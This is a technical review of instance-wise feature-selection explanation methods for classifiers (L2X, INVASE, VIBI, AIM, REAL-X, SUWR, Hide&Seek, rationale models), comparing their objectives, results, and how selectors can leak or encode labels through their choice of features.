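In 2019, Yoon and colleagues reported that INVASE significantly outperformed the best existing methods on synthetic and real data. They said its main advance over those methods was the ability to select subsets of different sizes.

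### VIBI: a charge for information about the input

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, keep the fixed k and the repeated draws of L2X. Their method, VIBI, adds a second goal. An explanation T, which is the input with most of its features hidden, should carry much information about the output and little about the input:

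I(T; Y) − β I(X; T)

The weight β sets the trade-off, and with β = 0 the method is the same as L2X. The idea comes from the information bottleneck principle, under which a good summary of data keeps what matters for a prediction and discards the rest.

Bang and colleagues argue that counting features isn't enough to keep an explanation short. If a film review uses the word "great" many times, the selections "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both contain two words, but the first is redundant. They expect the new term to favour the second.

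The term probably doesn't do this in practice. I(X; T) is too hard to compute, so VIBI replaces it with an upper bound, the average of D(p(z | x) ‖ r(z)) plus a constant, where z is the mask and r(z) is a reference distribution over masks that is the same for every input. This divergence depends on the positions the selector favours, not on the words in those positions, so selecting a second "great" is penalized no more than selecting a new word.

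The term discourages the selector from being too certain. If the reference distribution is uniform over 400 word positions, a selector that always picks the same word incurs a penalty of log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. One that picks evenly among ten words incurs 5.3 bits. Bang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which reduces these penalties to 0.86 and 0.53 bits, still large compared with the one bit, at most, that a positive-or-negative label can carry.

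In their experiments, Bang and colleagues found a problem with the smoothed masks that both L2X and VIBI use. During training, features outside the selection keep small weights, and some of their content may reach the predictor. They therefore measured how often the trained predictor matched the model, first with smoothed masks and then with hard masks that removed every feature outside the top k. The percentages are the best of three runs.

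| Features shown | L2X, smoothed | VIBI, smoothed | L2X, hard | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of a review | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Five words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Three groups of five words | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| Four of 49 image patches | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Ten of 49 image patches | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

With smoothed masks, the two methods perform almost equally. With hard masks both get worse, and L2X falls by 30 points on four patches. Bang and colleagues attribute the drop to information that had leaked through the small weights, and they credit the compression term with reducing the leak. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that the predictor was trained only on smoothed masks. VIBI's advantage is clear on images of digits and slight or absent on text.

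Human readers who saw five words selected by VIBI chose the same label as the classifier 44.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for L2X and 33.8% for LIME. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 84.4% from 2018, because readers in that test saw ten words and neutral answers didn't count. Here "neutral" was one of three options and could never match the classifier's label. Sixteen graduate students also rated explanations of digits on a scale from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.53, barely ahead of a simple map of the model's gradients at 3.45, while L2X averaged 1.94.

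Bang and colleagues also used VIBI to decide when to trust a model that predicted whether a receptor on an immune cell would bind to a given protein fragment. The model identified 79% of the bindings in the database it was trained on but only 40% in another database. For some receptors in the second database, VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in the same positions as in a known receptor for the same fragment. The model identified the bindings of these receptors significantly better than those of the others. Bang and colleagues suggest accepting a positive prediction when there is such a match, but their comparison included only receptors that do bind, so it can't show how many false positives the rule would accept.

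### AIM: weights for every class

Changing k in L2X or VIBI requires training a new selector, which may rank the features differently. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* that L2X explanations of film reviews didn't always become more faithful as k increased. A selector trained with k = 10 could leave out words that one trained with k = 5 had chosen.

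Their own method, AIM, doesn't use k in training. It combines a trained selector with LIME's idea of approximating the model by a linear one near each input. Three networks train together:

- The selector gives each feature a probability and makes independent yes-or-no choices, as in INVASE. It uses smoothed masks, though, so gradients can pass through them.
- The explainer produces a table of weights for each input, with one row per feature and one column per class. To predict what the model will do with a masked input, it adds up the weights of the visible features for each class.
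- The predictor tries to reproduce the model's original output from the masked input, as in L2X. This keeps the selector focused on features that support the original prediction.

Another term in the loss pushes the weights of unimportant features towards zero. To explain a prediction, AIM returns the features with the highest weights in the explainer's column for the predicted class. The user can decide after training how many to show. Vo and colleagues don't use the selector's probabilities to choose these features, because features that each look useful may not make a good set.

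The comparison used film reviews, social media posts that might contain hate speech, and news articles on four topics. Each method selected ten words, and the table shows how often the original classifier, given only those words, gave the same label as it did for the full text. The computing time in minutes is in brackets.

| Data | AIM | L2X | VIBI | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% (11) | 84.8% (7) | 56.8% (8) | 79.0% (551) |
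| Social media posts | 93.0% (3) | 75.3% (2) | 67.3% (2) | 80.6% (222) |
| News articles | 97.9% (11) | 90.1% (22) | 66.6% (15) | 86.6% (137) |

VIBI does far worse than L2X in Vo and colleagues' test, although Bang and colleagues had found the two about equal on text. Vo and colleagues point out that the earlier test measured the accuracy of VIBI's own predictor, whereas theirs runs the original model on the selected words. A predictor trained alongside the selector can predict well from the selected words even when the original model does poorly on them.

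The same difference may explain some of AIM's lead over L2X. AIM's explainer learns from the model's responses to masked inputs, which are also what the test uses, while L2X learns only from the model's responses to complete inputs.

AIM also did best with human readers. Thirty students judged the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten selected words each. Excluding neutral answers, they were right 90.1% of the time with AIM, 84.1% with LIME and 83.0% with L2X. The test included only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether the words would help someone notice a classifier's mistake.

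Because the explainer has a column for every class, AIM can also select words in favour of a label that the model didn't choose. For film reviews, ten words selected for one label made the classifier return that label for 98% of all test reviews, and ten words selected for the other label did so for 99%. With four news topics, the figure ranged from 55% to 85%.

Vo and colleagues present this as a strength, and it could help someone see which words support each label. But it also weakens the 99.6% figure. If nearly every review contains ten words that would produce a positive label and ten that would produce a negative one, reproducing the original label from ten words is poor evidence that those words were the reason for it.

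### Gradients, settings and speed

| Method | Set before training | Selection during training | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Number of features k | k draws that may coincide | Smoothed mask |
| INVASE | Charge per feature λ | Independent yes-or-no choices | Score function with a baseline |
| VIBI | k and the compression weight β | k draws that may coincide | Smoothed mask |
| AIM | Weights for two terms of the loss | Independent yes-or-no choices | Smoothed mask |

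With each of these methods, the user has to decide how many inputs an explanation includes. In L2X and VIBI, the user sets the number directly. In INVASE, the user sets a penalty on the number of selected inputs, and its effect is hard to predict. In AIM, the user chooses the number after training.

*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* explains that score-function gradients typically have high variance, while smoothing allows low-variance gradients. Chen and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring the Gumbel-softmax trick. However, smoothing causes the leak that Bang and colleagues measured. INVASE has noisier gradients, but its predictor trains on the same kind of mask that users see.

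All four methods do most of their computation during training, before they explain any predictions. On the synthetic tasks of 2018, L2X explained 10,000 cases much faster than LIME or SHAP, even with its training time included. In the comparison by Vo and colleagues, LIME took about 80 times as long as L2X on film reviews but only six times as long on news articles. Their speed advantage grows with the number of predictions to explain, because each additional one takes a single pass through the selector. To explain one decision, such as a rejected loan application, training a selector on thousands of other cases would probably take longer than running LIME once.

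## How the choice of inputs can reveal the answer by itself

L2X and INVASE train the selector and the predictor together, so the selector can learn to signal the output through its choice of features. For example, suppose the output is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, and the selector shows coin 1 when the output is 0 and coin 2 when it is 1. The value of a single coin carries no information about the output, but the mask, which determines which coin is visible, conveys a full bit, so a predictor that uses it can be right every time. This is known as encoding. A selection encodes the output if the choice of features reveals information about the output beyond what their values reveal.

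As noted earlier, the theorem behind L2X assumes that the choice of features reveals nothing by itself. It measures message length with the fixed-subset conditional P(Y | x_S). For either coin this forecast is 50:50 and the message takes 1 bit, so by the theorem's measure the selection is worthless. But in training, the predictor receives only inputs that the selector has masked. It therefore learns P(Y | x_S, S), the distribution of the output given the visible values and the fact that the selector chose S. For the coins this forecast is certain, and the message takes 0 bits. The information that joint training maximises has two parts:

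I(S, X_S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(X_S; Y | S)

I(S; Y) is the information about Y that comes from the choice of features alone, and I(X_S; Y | S) is the information that their values add. Training rewards both equally. In the coin example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits.

Even a sensible selector can have this effect. The lender discussed earlier approves only applicants who meet three independent conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one. With k = 1, the best selector under the theorem shows refused applicants a condition they failed and approved applicants a condition they met, which leaves 2 bits for an approved applicant's message. But this selector shows a met condition only when the applicant failed none, so anyone who knows the rule can infer the approval. By the theorem's measure, the selection conveys 0.29 bits on average, but it actually conveys all 0.54 bits of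 the lender's decision.

### What the best selector would do

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved two lemmas about problems with methods that train both networks together and penalize each feature shown. INVASE uses such a penalty. L2X doesn't, but the same problems arise when the user sets k just high enough for accurate predictions.

The lemma on encoding assumes that the features fully determine the output and that there are at least as many features as classes. Under these assumptions, the best selector shows at most one feature. Each class can be assigned its own feature. The selector determines the class from the complete input and shows only the feature assigned to it, which the predictor uses to look up the class. The predictions are already perfect, so showing a second feature would increase the penalty without improving them. An image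 of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only ten possible classes, so there are more than enough pixels to assign one to each class.

Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain outputs by letting each mask encode a probabilistic prediction. There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, which is enough to encode the probability of one of two classes to five decimal places, whatever the pixels' values.

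The other lemma concerns control-flow features. In the three-input example, the output is x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. A complete explanation shows x₁ and whichever of the other two applies. But the selector can show x₂ alone when x₁ is 1 and x₃ alone when x₁ is 0, because the predictor can infer x₁ from which feature is visible. This gives the same accuracy with one feature fewer, so the penalty on the number of features shown favours leaving out x₁. The same reasoning applies to any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features.

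But the proof compares only these two selectors. A selector that encodes the output directly could incur a smaller penalty than either, and it could use any feature as its signal, including x₁. A safer conclusion is that the training objective does not reward showing a control-flow feature.

Such an omission could be serious in medicine. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level makes heart imaging relevant to the risk of death, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more relevant. An explanation could show the scan but omit the blood test that made it relevant.

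Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that an explanation can omit a relevant feature even when there are no branches. Suppose a café sells ice cream only on days of at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every cooler day, and the predictor can treat the missing value as "below 25°C". If half of all days are cooler, the explanation omits the only relevant feature half of the time without reducing accuracy. More generally, if the output depends only on which of several ranges a feature falls into, the selector can hide the feature whenever it falls into the most common range. They add that training may fail to find this solution.

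### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose a test for encoding called EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. These masks don't depend on the input, so they carry no information about the output. All subsets are equally likely, and the training objective averages one objective per subset, so the best forecast for each subset is its fixed-subset conditional. To test a selector, an analyst gives EVAL-X the inputs that the selector has masked and measures how accurately EVAL-X predicts the output. The selector for the two coins would score 50%.

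Their explanation method, REAL-X, uses the same kind of predictor during training. The selector learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each feature it selects. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn to infer the answer from which features the selector chose. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

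EVAL-X uses a single network to learn the predictions for every subset of features, which is difficult. To check it on tasks with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUROCs from EVAL-X were lower than those from the separate models by at most 0.027, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

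The experiment on handwritten digits used, for each method, the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8% that a model reached with all the pixels.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, but under EVAL-X its accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the most common digit. BASE-X's accuracy also dropped sharply, which suggests that joint training is the cause. BASE-X marked some ones and sevens with only a few pixels or none.

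The size of REAL-X's lead is less certain. Its penalty per pixel was half that of INVASE and BASE-X, so it may have revealed more pixels. EVAL-X's training masks are also made by coin flips, which leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible. It almost never trains on masks that show only a few pixels, so its predictions for them are extrapolations. This affects the figures for INVASE and BASE-X, but L2X's poor result still stands, since one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. A good score doesn't rule out encoding either, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found with deliberately encoded text explanations.

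The synthetic tests had 11 normally distributed features. The sign of feature 11 determined which of two formulas set the probability of a positive label, and the two formulas used different features. Feature 11 was therefore a control-flow feature and belonged in every explanation.

| Formulas | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features, or sum of four squares | 100% | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
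| Product of two features, or sum of four different terms | 100% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Sum of four squares, or sum of four different terms | 100% | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The percentages show how often each method selected feature 11. INVASE with its own predictor usually predicted the labels slightly better than REAL-X, but slightly worse under EVAL-X. REAL-X selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections in the top row's task, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

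Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods on 5,000 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but only 54.0% accurate under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These ranks are relative, so they don't show how often the radiologists could have made the diagnosis from REAL-X's selection alone.

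### Information about the output and about hidden features

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of information that a mask can leak. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose the feature set S changes the distribution of the output, so that P(y | x_S, S) differs from P(y | x_S). It has feature leakage if this knowledge changes the distribution of the hidden features.

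Their example has two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the output is their sum:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The selector passes only three of the eight values to the predictor, but what the predictor receives is different for each row, so it can recover both inputs and the output.

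Feature leakage doesn't always imply label leakage, even when features and labels are correlated, although Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose the output equals x₁, and the selector always shows x₁ but adds x₃ only when x₂ is 1. If the features are independent, the mask reveals whether x₂ is 1 but gives no new information about the output. Label leakage does imply feature leakage if the selector uses only the features. If the selector's choice leaves the distribution of the hidden features unchanged, it also leaves the forecast of the output unchanged, because that forecast is an average over the hidden features.

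They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S. For labels, this follows from Bayes' rule:

P(y | x_S, S) / P(y | x_S) = P(S | x_S, y) / P(S | x_S)

If the output doesn't affect the choice once the visible values are known, both ratios are 1. We can also use the criterion to test a selector by changing a hidden value and checking whether the selector would still choose the same subset with the same probability. The selector for the two coins fails this test. If both coins are 1, it shows coin 1, but changing coin 2 to 0 also changes the output, and the selector shows coin 2 instead. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) also defines encoding in terms of conditional dependence.

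### Revealing features one at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method that satisfies their criterion, called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion). It makes a selection as follows:

1. All features start hidden.
2. The selector decides whether to stop, using only the values that are already visible.
3. If it continues, it uses the same values to choose which features to reveal next. It can never hide a feature again.
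4. When the selector stops or reaches a set number of steps, the predictor makes its forecast from the visible features.

A feature that stays hidden can't have influenced any of these decisions, so the selection has no leakage, regardless of how the networks are trained. The intermediate predictions also show how the prediction changed as each feature was revealed.

The drawback is that SUWR must choose the first input before seeing any of their values. For the lender, it might always start with condition A, stop if the applicant failed it, and otherwise continue to B and then C. It would show 1.75 conditions on average. Someone who failed only C would see all three, even though C alone explains the refusal. Choosing only C because the applicant met A and B would count as leakage, which suggests that the criterion is stricter than a refused applicant would want.

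Avoiding leakage can even make instance-wise selection impossible. Suppose a selector always shows exactly one feature, and any combination of feature values can occur. Without leakage, the probability of showing a feature can depend only on that feature's value. If only feature i changes, the probabilities for all the other features stay the same, and since the total must remain 1, the probability for i can't change either. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the input. For example, if L2X shows one sentence per film review and any combination of sentences is possible, it can avoid leakage only by choosing the sentence's position independently of the review's text.

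Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every selector without leakage if all combinations of values can occur. Three yes-or-no features are enough for a counterexample. Let a selector use these rules:

- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, show those two.
- If x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, show those two.
- If x₃ = 0 and x₁ = 1, show those two.
- If all three are equal, show all of them.

Exactly one rule applies to each input, and each rule depends only on the values it reveals, so there is no leakage. But SUWR can't produce these selections, because it would have to choose the first feature to reveal without using any values, and each of the three features has to stay hidden for some inputs.

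To test existing methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a problem with ten yes-or-no features, small enough that they could calculate the lowest error any selector could achieve without leakage for a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the output depends on all ten. SUWR's error came close to the limit but did not fall below it.

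Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent encoding, and the lender example can reconcile that aim with the result for REAL-X. The method keeps its predictor from using a code, but its selector's choices still depend on hidden values. Because the predictor hasn't learned the code, it gives an approved applicant with one visible met condition only a 1/4 chance of approval. The selector still examines all three conditions and, for every refused applicant, reveals one that they failed. The average message takes 0.25 bits, compared with at least 0.41 bits if the selector chose one condition without examining any.

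SUWR also did well on separate test data. The next table shows results for the task that combines a product of two features with a sum of four squares. A predictor given exactly the relevant features had an AUROC of 0.818.

| Method | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | Feature 11 found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 79.2% | 34.7% | 56.5% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 91% | 10.2% | 56% | 0.792 |
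| TabNet | 91.5% | 29.5% | 99.7% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 99.9% | 41.9% | 100% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 98.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 0.810 |

INVASE selected the fewest irrelevant features but missed feature 11 almost half the time. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that SUWR predicts better because leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit their training data. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of leakage from the effects of other differences between the methods.

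On images of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that showed the same ten patches of every image. REAL-X did worse than the fixed-patch method on both clothing and digits. SUWR runs its selector once per step, which becomes slow when an explanation needs many features, although it can reveal several features at a time.

### Replacing hidden features with random values

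Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but removes the visible gap that a hidden feature leaves. It fills the gap by marginal replacement, as quantitative input influence does when it redraws a single input. The selector gives each feature a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ

where x̂ᵢ is the random replacement. A mask value of 0.8 passes on 80% of the original value and 20% of the replacement. As with the smoothed masks in L2X, gradients can pass through these partial masks. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

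The loss adds a penalty for the average mask value, and the weight of this penalty grows during training:

λₜ = (t/T)² λ_max

Here t is the current round of training and T is the last. Halfway through training, the penalty is only a quarter of its maximum, so the predictor can learn which features are useful before the penalty strongly pushes the selector to hide them. On the synthetic tasks, the method found 98% of the relevant features with this schedule, compared with 78% when the penalty grew linearly.

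Random replacement makes a code harder to learn but, in theory, still possible. Replacement values drawn separately can form impossible combinations, which the predictor could use as a signal. If three lifting tests always agree, for example, one that disagrees must be a replacement. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it much harder to exploit than a fixed blank, because the predictor would first have to learn how the features normally go together.

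They also state that conditional replacement prevents leakage because masked inputs then have the same distribution as real ones. Their proof treats the selected subset as fixed, although the selector chooses it based on the input. The café is a counterexample. Suppose that half of all days reach 25°C and that the selector hides the temperature on cooler days. Temperature is the only feature, so marginal and conditional replacement are the same. The predictor receives a temperature below 25°C only when the selector has hidden the real one and the random replacement is low. A low temperature therefore always means that the café sold no ice cream, even though the number itself is noise. The masked input carries 0.31 bits about the sales, compared with 0.19 bits if the selector hid the temperature on a random half of days. If a fixed blank replaced the temperature on cooler days, the masked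 input would carry the full bit, so random replacement removes much of the leak but not all of it.

Partial masks can also leak information. A yes-or-no feature with a mask value of 0.1 counts as hidden, but the predictor still receives 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, depending on the original value and its replacement. Each number corresponds to exactly one combination of the two, so the predictor could recover the original value perfectly. Most of the experiments used continuous features, where recovery is much harder.

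Hide&Seek did well on the three synthetic tasks with a control-flow feature. The table gives medians over 20 runs, and the times cover training on 10,000 cases and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Feature 11 found | Relevant features found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |

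INVASE's 51% is close to the 50% that the theory of hidden ranges allows, because feature 11 is negative half the time. When Ellinson and colleagues added feature 11 by hand wherever INVASE had omitted it, the share of relevant features selected rose to at least 99.8% on all three tasks, so feature 11 accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses.

The times depend partly on the implementations. INVASE had about 100,000 parameters and trained for 10,000 rounds, while Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters and trained for 500 rounds.

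Replacing features separately should be easiest to exploit when the features are strongly correlated. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the tests with correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features, and Hide&Seek still found feature 11 at least 99.4% of the time. Replacements that preserve the correlations better gave no improvement. These results are good evidence against one kind of leakage, the omission of a control-flow feature, but the tests don't cover other kinds.

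A harder test used 30,000 records of credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial labels from these features so they knew which ones mattered. In the last three tasks, age was the control-flow feature. Each cell gives the share of relevant features found, followed by the share of selected features that were irrelevant.

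| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 100%, 1% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 22% |
| Sum of four squares | 67%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 49%, 13% |
| Sum of four different terms | 100%, 0% | 98%, 0% | 63%, 11% |
| Product or squares, by age | 87%, 34% | 58%, 31% | 63%, 35% |
| Product or different terms, by age | 96%, 28% | 80%, 28% | 79%, 41% |
| Squares or different terms, by age | 87%, 39% | 73%, 31% | 48%, 38% |

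INVASE was clearly better on the sum of squares, which has no control-flow feature for it to omit. It found every relevant feature there, while Hide&Seek found 67%. Hide&Seek found the largest share of the relevant features in all three tasks that depend on age, but about a third of the features it selected in those tasks were irrelevant. Hide&Seek and INVASE predicted which customers actually defaulted about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.771, and REAL-X reached 0.756.

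### Different results for the same method

L2X's results vary widely between papers, even on the same task. For the combination of a product and a sum of squares, they were:

| Test | Training cases | Relevant features found |
|---|---|---|
| Jethani and colleagues | 10,000 | 78.5% |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues | 10,000 | 79.2% |
| Ellinson and colleagues | 10,000 | 44% |
| Ellinson and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 83% |

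In the tests by Ellinson and colleagues, L2X selected five of the 11 features. Five features picked at random would include 45% of the relevant ones on average. L2X's selections included 44%, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about this task from 10,000 cases. Its rate of about 58% for feature 11 is therefore weak evidence of encoding. The 96.0% accuracy from one pixel is much stronger evidence, because a selector that had learned nothing could not have produced it.

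REAL-X's results also vary between papers. Irrelevant features made up 10.7% of its selections on this task in the original paper, 15% in tests by Ellinson and colleagues, and 41.9% in tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

Some comparisons don't use the same data. Ellinson and colleagues found that the formula for the sum of four different terms in the L2X and INVASE papers doesn't match the code released with them. In the INVASE paper, for instance, one term is −10 sin(2x₇), while the code has −10 sin(0.2x₇). Over a typical range of x₇, the first oscillates and the second falls steadily. Oosterhuis and colleagues describe their data with the sin(2x₇) version, while the other two papers use the sin(0.2x₇) version, so scores on tasks with this formula may not be comparable.

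## Selecting words and sentences as reasons for a text classification

Chen and colleagues applied L2X to film-review classifiers they had already trained. Two years earlier, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had built the selection into the classifier itself. Their model picks a few words from a text, which they call a rationale, and predicts the label from those words alone. Most later select-then-predict models also train a selector network and a predictor network together.

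### Short phrases that suffice for a prediction

Let zₜ be 1 if the selector shows word t and 0 if it hides it. Training lowers the average of

prediction loss + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term is a sparsity penalty that adds λ₁ for every word shown. The λ₂ term is a continuity penalty that adds λ₂ for every switch between shown and hidden words. In their main experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A four-word phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, so its total penalty is 8λ₁. Four scattered words have eight switches, so their total penalty is 20λ₁. Like INVASE, the method samples exact zeros and ones and uses the score-function gradient.

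The main test used 1.58 million beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, averaging 145 words each. Reviewers rate each beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give an overall rating. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discusses. The table shows the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect.

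| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector that takes its earlier choices into account | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Selector that chooses each word independently | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

The methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. A word counts as correct if it is in the right sentence, even if it expresses no opinion. Ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 0.64. Lei and colleagues feared this would confuse the model, so they also made the task easier by training it on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related.

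They also tested the method on finding similar questions in a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The search scored 54.6 on a standard measure of ranking quality when it used 12% of the words in each question, compared with 53.0 when it used the full text.

### Explaining the label instead of a trained model

Most of these models share the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states. They aim to select the text X_S that maximises I(X_S; Y), within limits on length and continuity. L2X has the same objective, but its Y is the output of an existing model, while here Y is usually the recorded label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the aim as explaining the connection between a text and its label.

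A company that wants to know why its current classifier rejected a complaint can't use such a method without replacing the classifier. The replacement may also be less accurate. In one test on beer reviews, a model whose predictor received only 10% of the words was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a classifier that used all the words.

The predictor can't use a word it never receives, but an unselected word can still affect which words the selector shows. Researchers often describe this design as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, but that guarantee covers only the predictor.

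### Two networks that settle on the worse sentence

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how joint training can get stuck. Suppose each review has two sentences. The first always reveals the label, and the second agrees with it 80% of the time. If the selector happens to start with the second sentence, the predictor learns to use that sentence and can only guess when it sees the first. The average loss in bits is then:

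| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 1 | 0.72 |

From the lower right cell, either network would increase the loss by changing alone, so both would have to change together to reach zero loss. In game theory, such a position is a Nash equilibrium. There are two here, one with a much higher loss than the other.

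Results for the standard model fit this account. Liu and colleagues trained it five times to select 10% of the words as reasons for classifying a beer's aroma. Its average F1 score against human-marked words was 43.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 21.7. F1 combines precision (the share of selected words that people marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the model selected). Four runs at about 54 and one at zero would give almost exactly these figures.

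The 2021 paper's fix, A2R, also gives the predictor information about the full text, through a soft selection that weights words instead of deleting them. When both networks were based on BERT, a pretrained language model, A2R raised F1 from 25.2 to 34.3 for appearance and from 32.0 to 41.2 for aroma. A second set of published results shows smaller gains, from 20.0 to 25.9 for appearance and from 27.6 to 29.8 for aroma.

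### Punctuation and colours as a code

The selector can also encode the label, as the previous section explained for L2X and INVASE. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had already described this problem for text, using the example of a selector that shows the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one.

They found signs of such a code in a model trained on short passages about a beer's appearance. For a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the model selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with a colour, so the selector could pick some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. The model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passages.

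Their repair adds a second predictor that predicts the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalized unless this predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's loss by at least a margin h. If the selector shows only a colour, the second predictor still sees "huge tan head" and predicts the label well, so the selector is penalized.

There is a further reason why this should work. The unselected words have gaps exactly where the selected words were, so they reveal the mask as well, and the second predictor can read any code that the main predictor can. If S is the set of selected words, meeting the margin therefore implies

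I(S; Y) ≤ I(S, X_S; Y) − h

The choice of words alone can carry at most h bits less information than the choice and the words together. Even with a small margin, the choice could still act as a code.

Yu and colleagues also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the whole text and then uses that prediction to choose words. This makes encoding easier, and the results on full beer reviews show its effect. The "second predictor" is the one that reads the unselected words.

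| Model | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| Standard with second predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Selector predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Selector predicts the label first, with second predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

Predicting the label first brought accuracy almost to the level achieved with the full text but made the selected words much worse. Adding the second predictor restored most of their quality but lowered accuracy by about one point. In the standard model, the second predictor mainly improved recall.

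The repair leaves some of the evidence outside the selection. When two people tried to guess the label of the short passages from the unselected words, they were right 63.5% of the time with the standard model and 58.0% with the full repair, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

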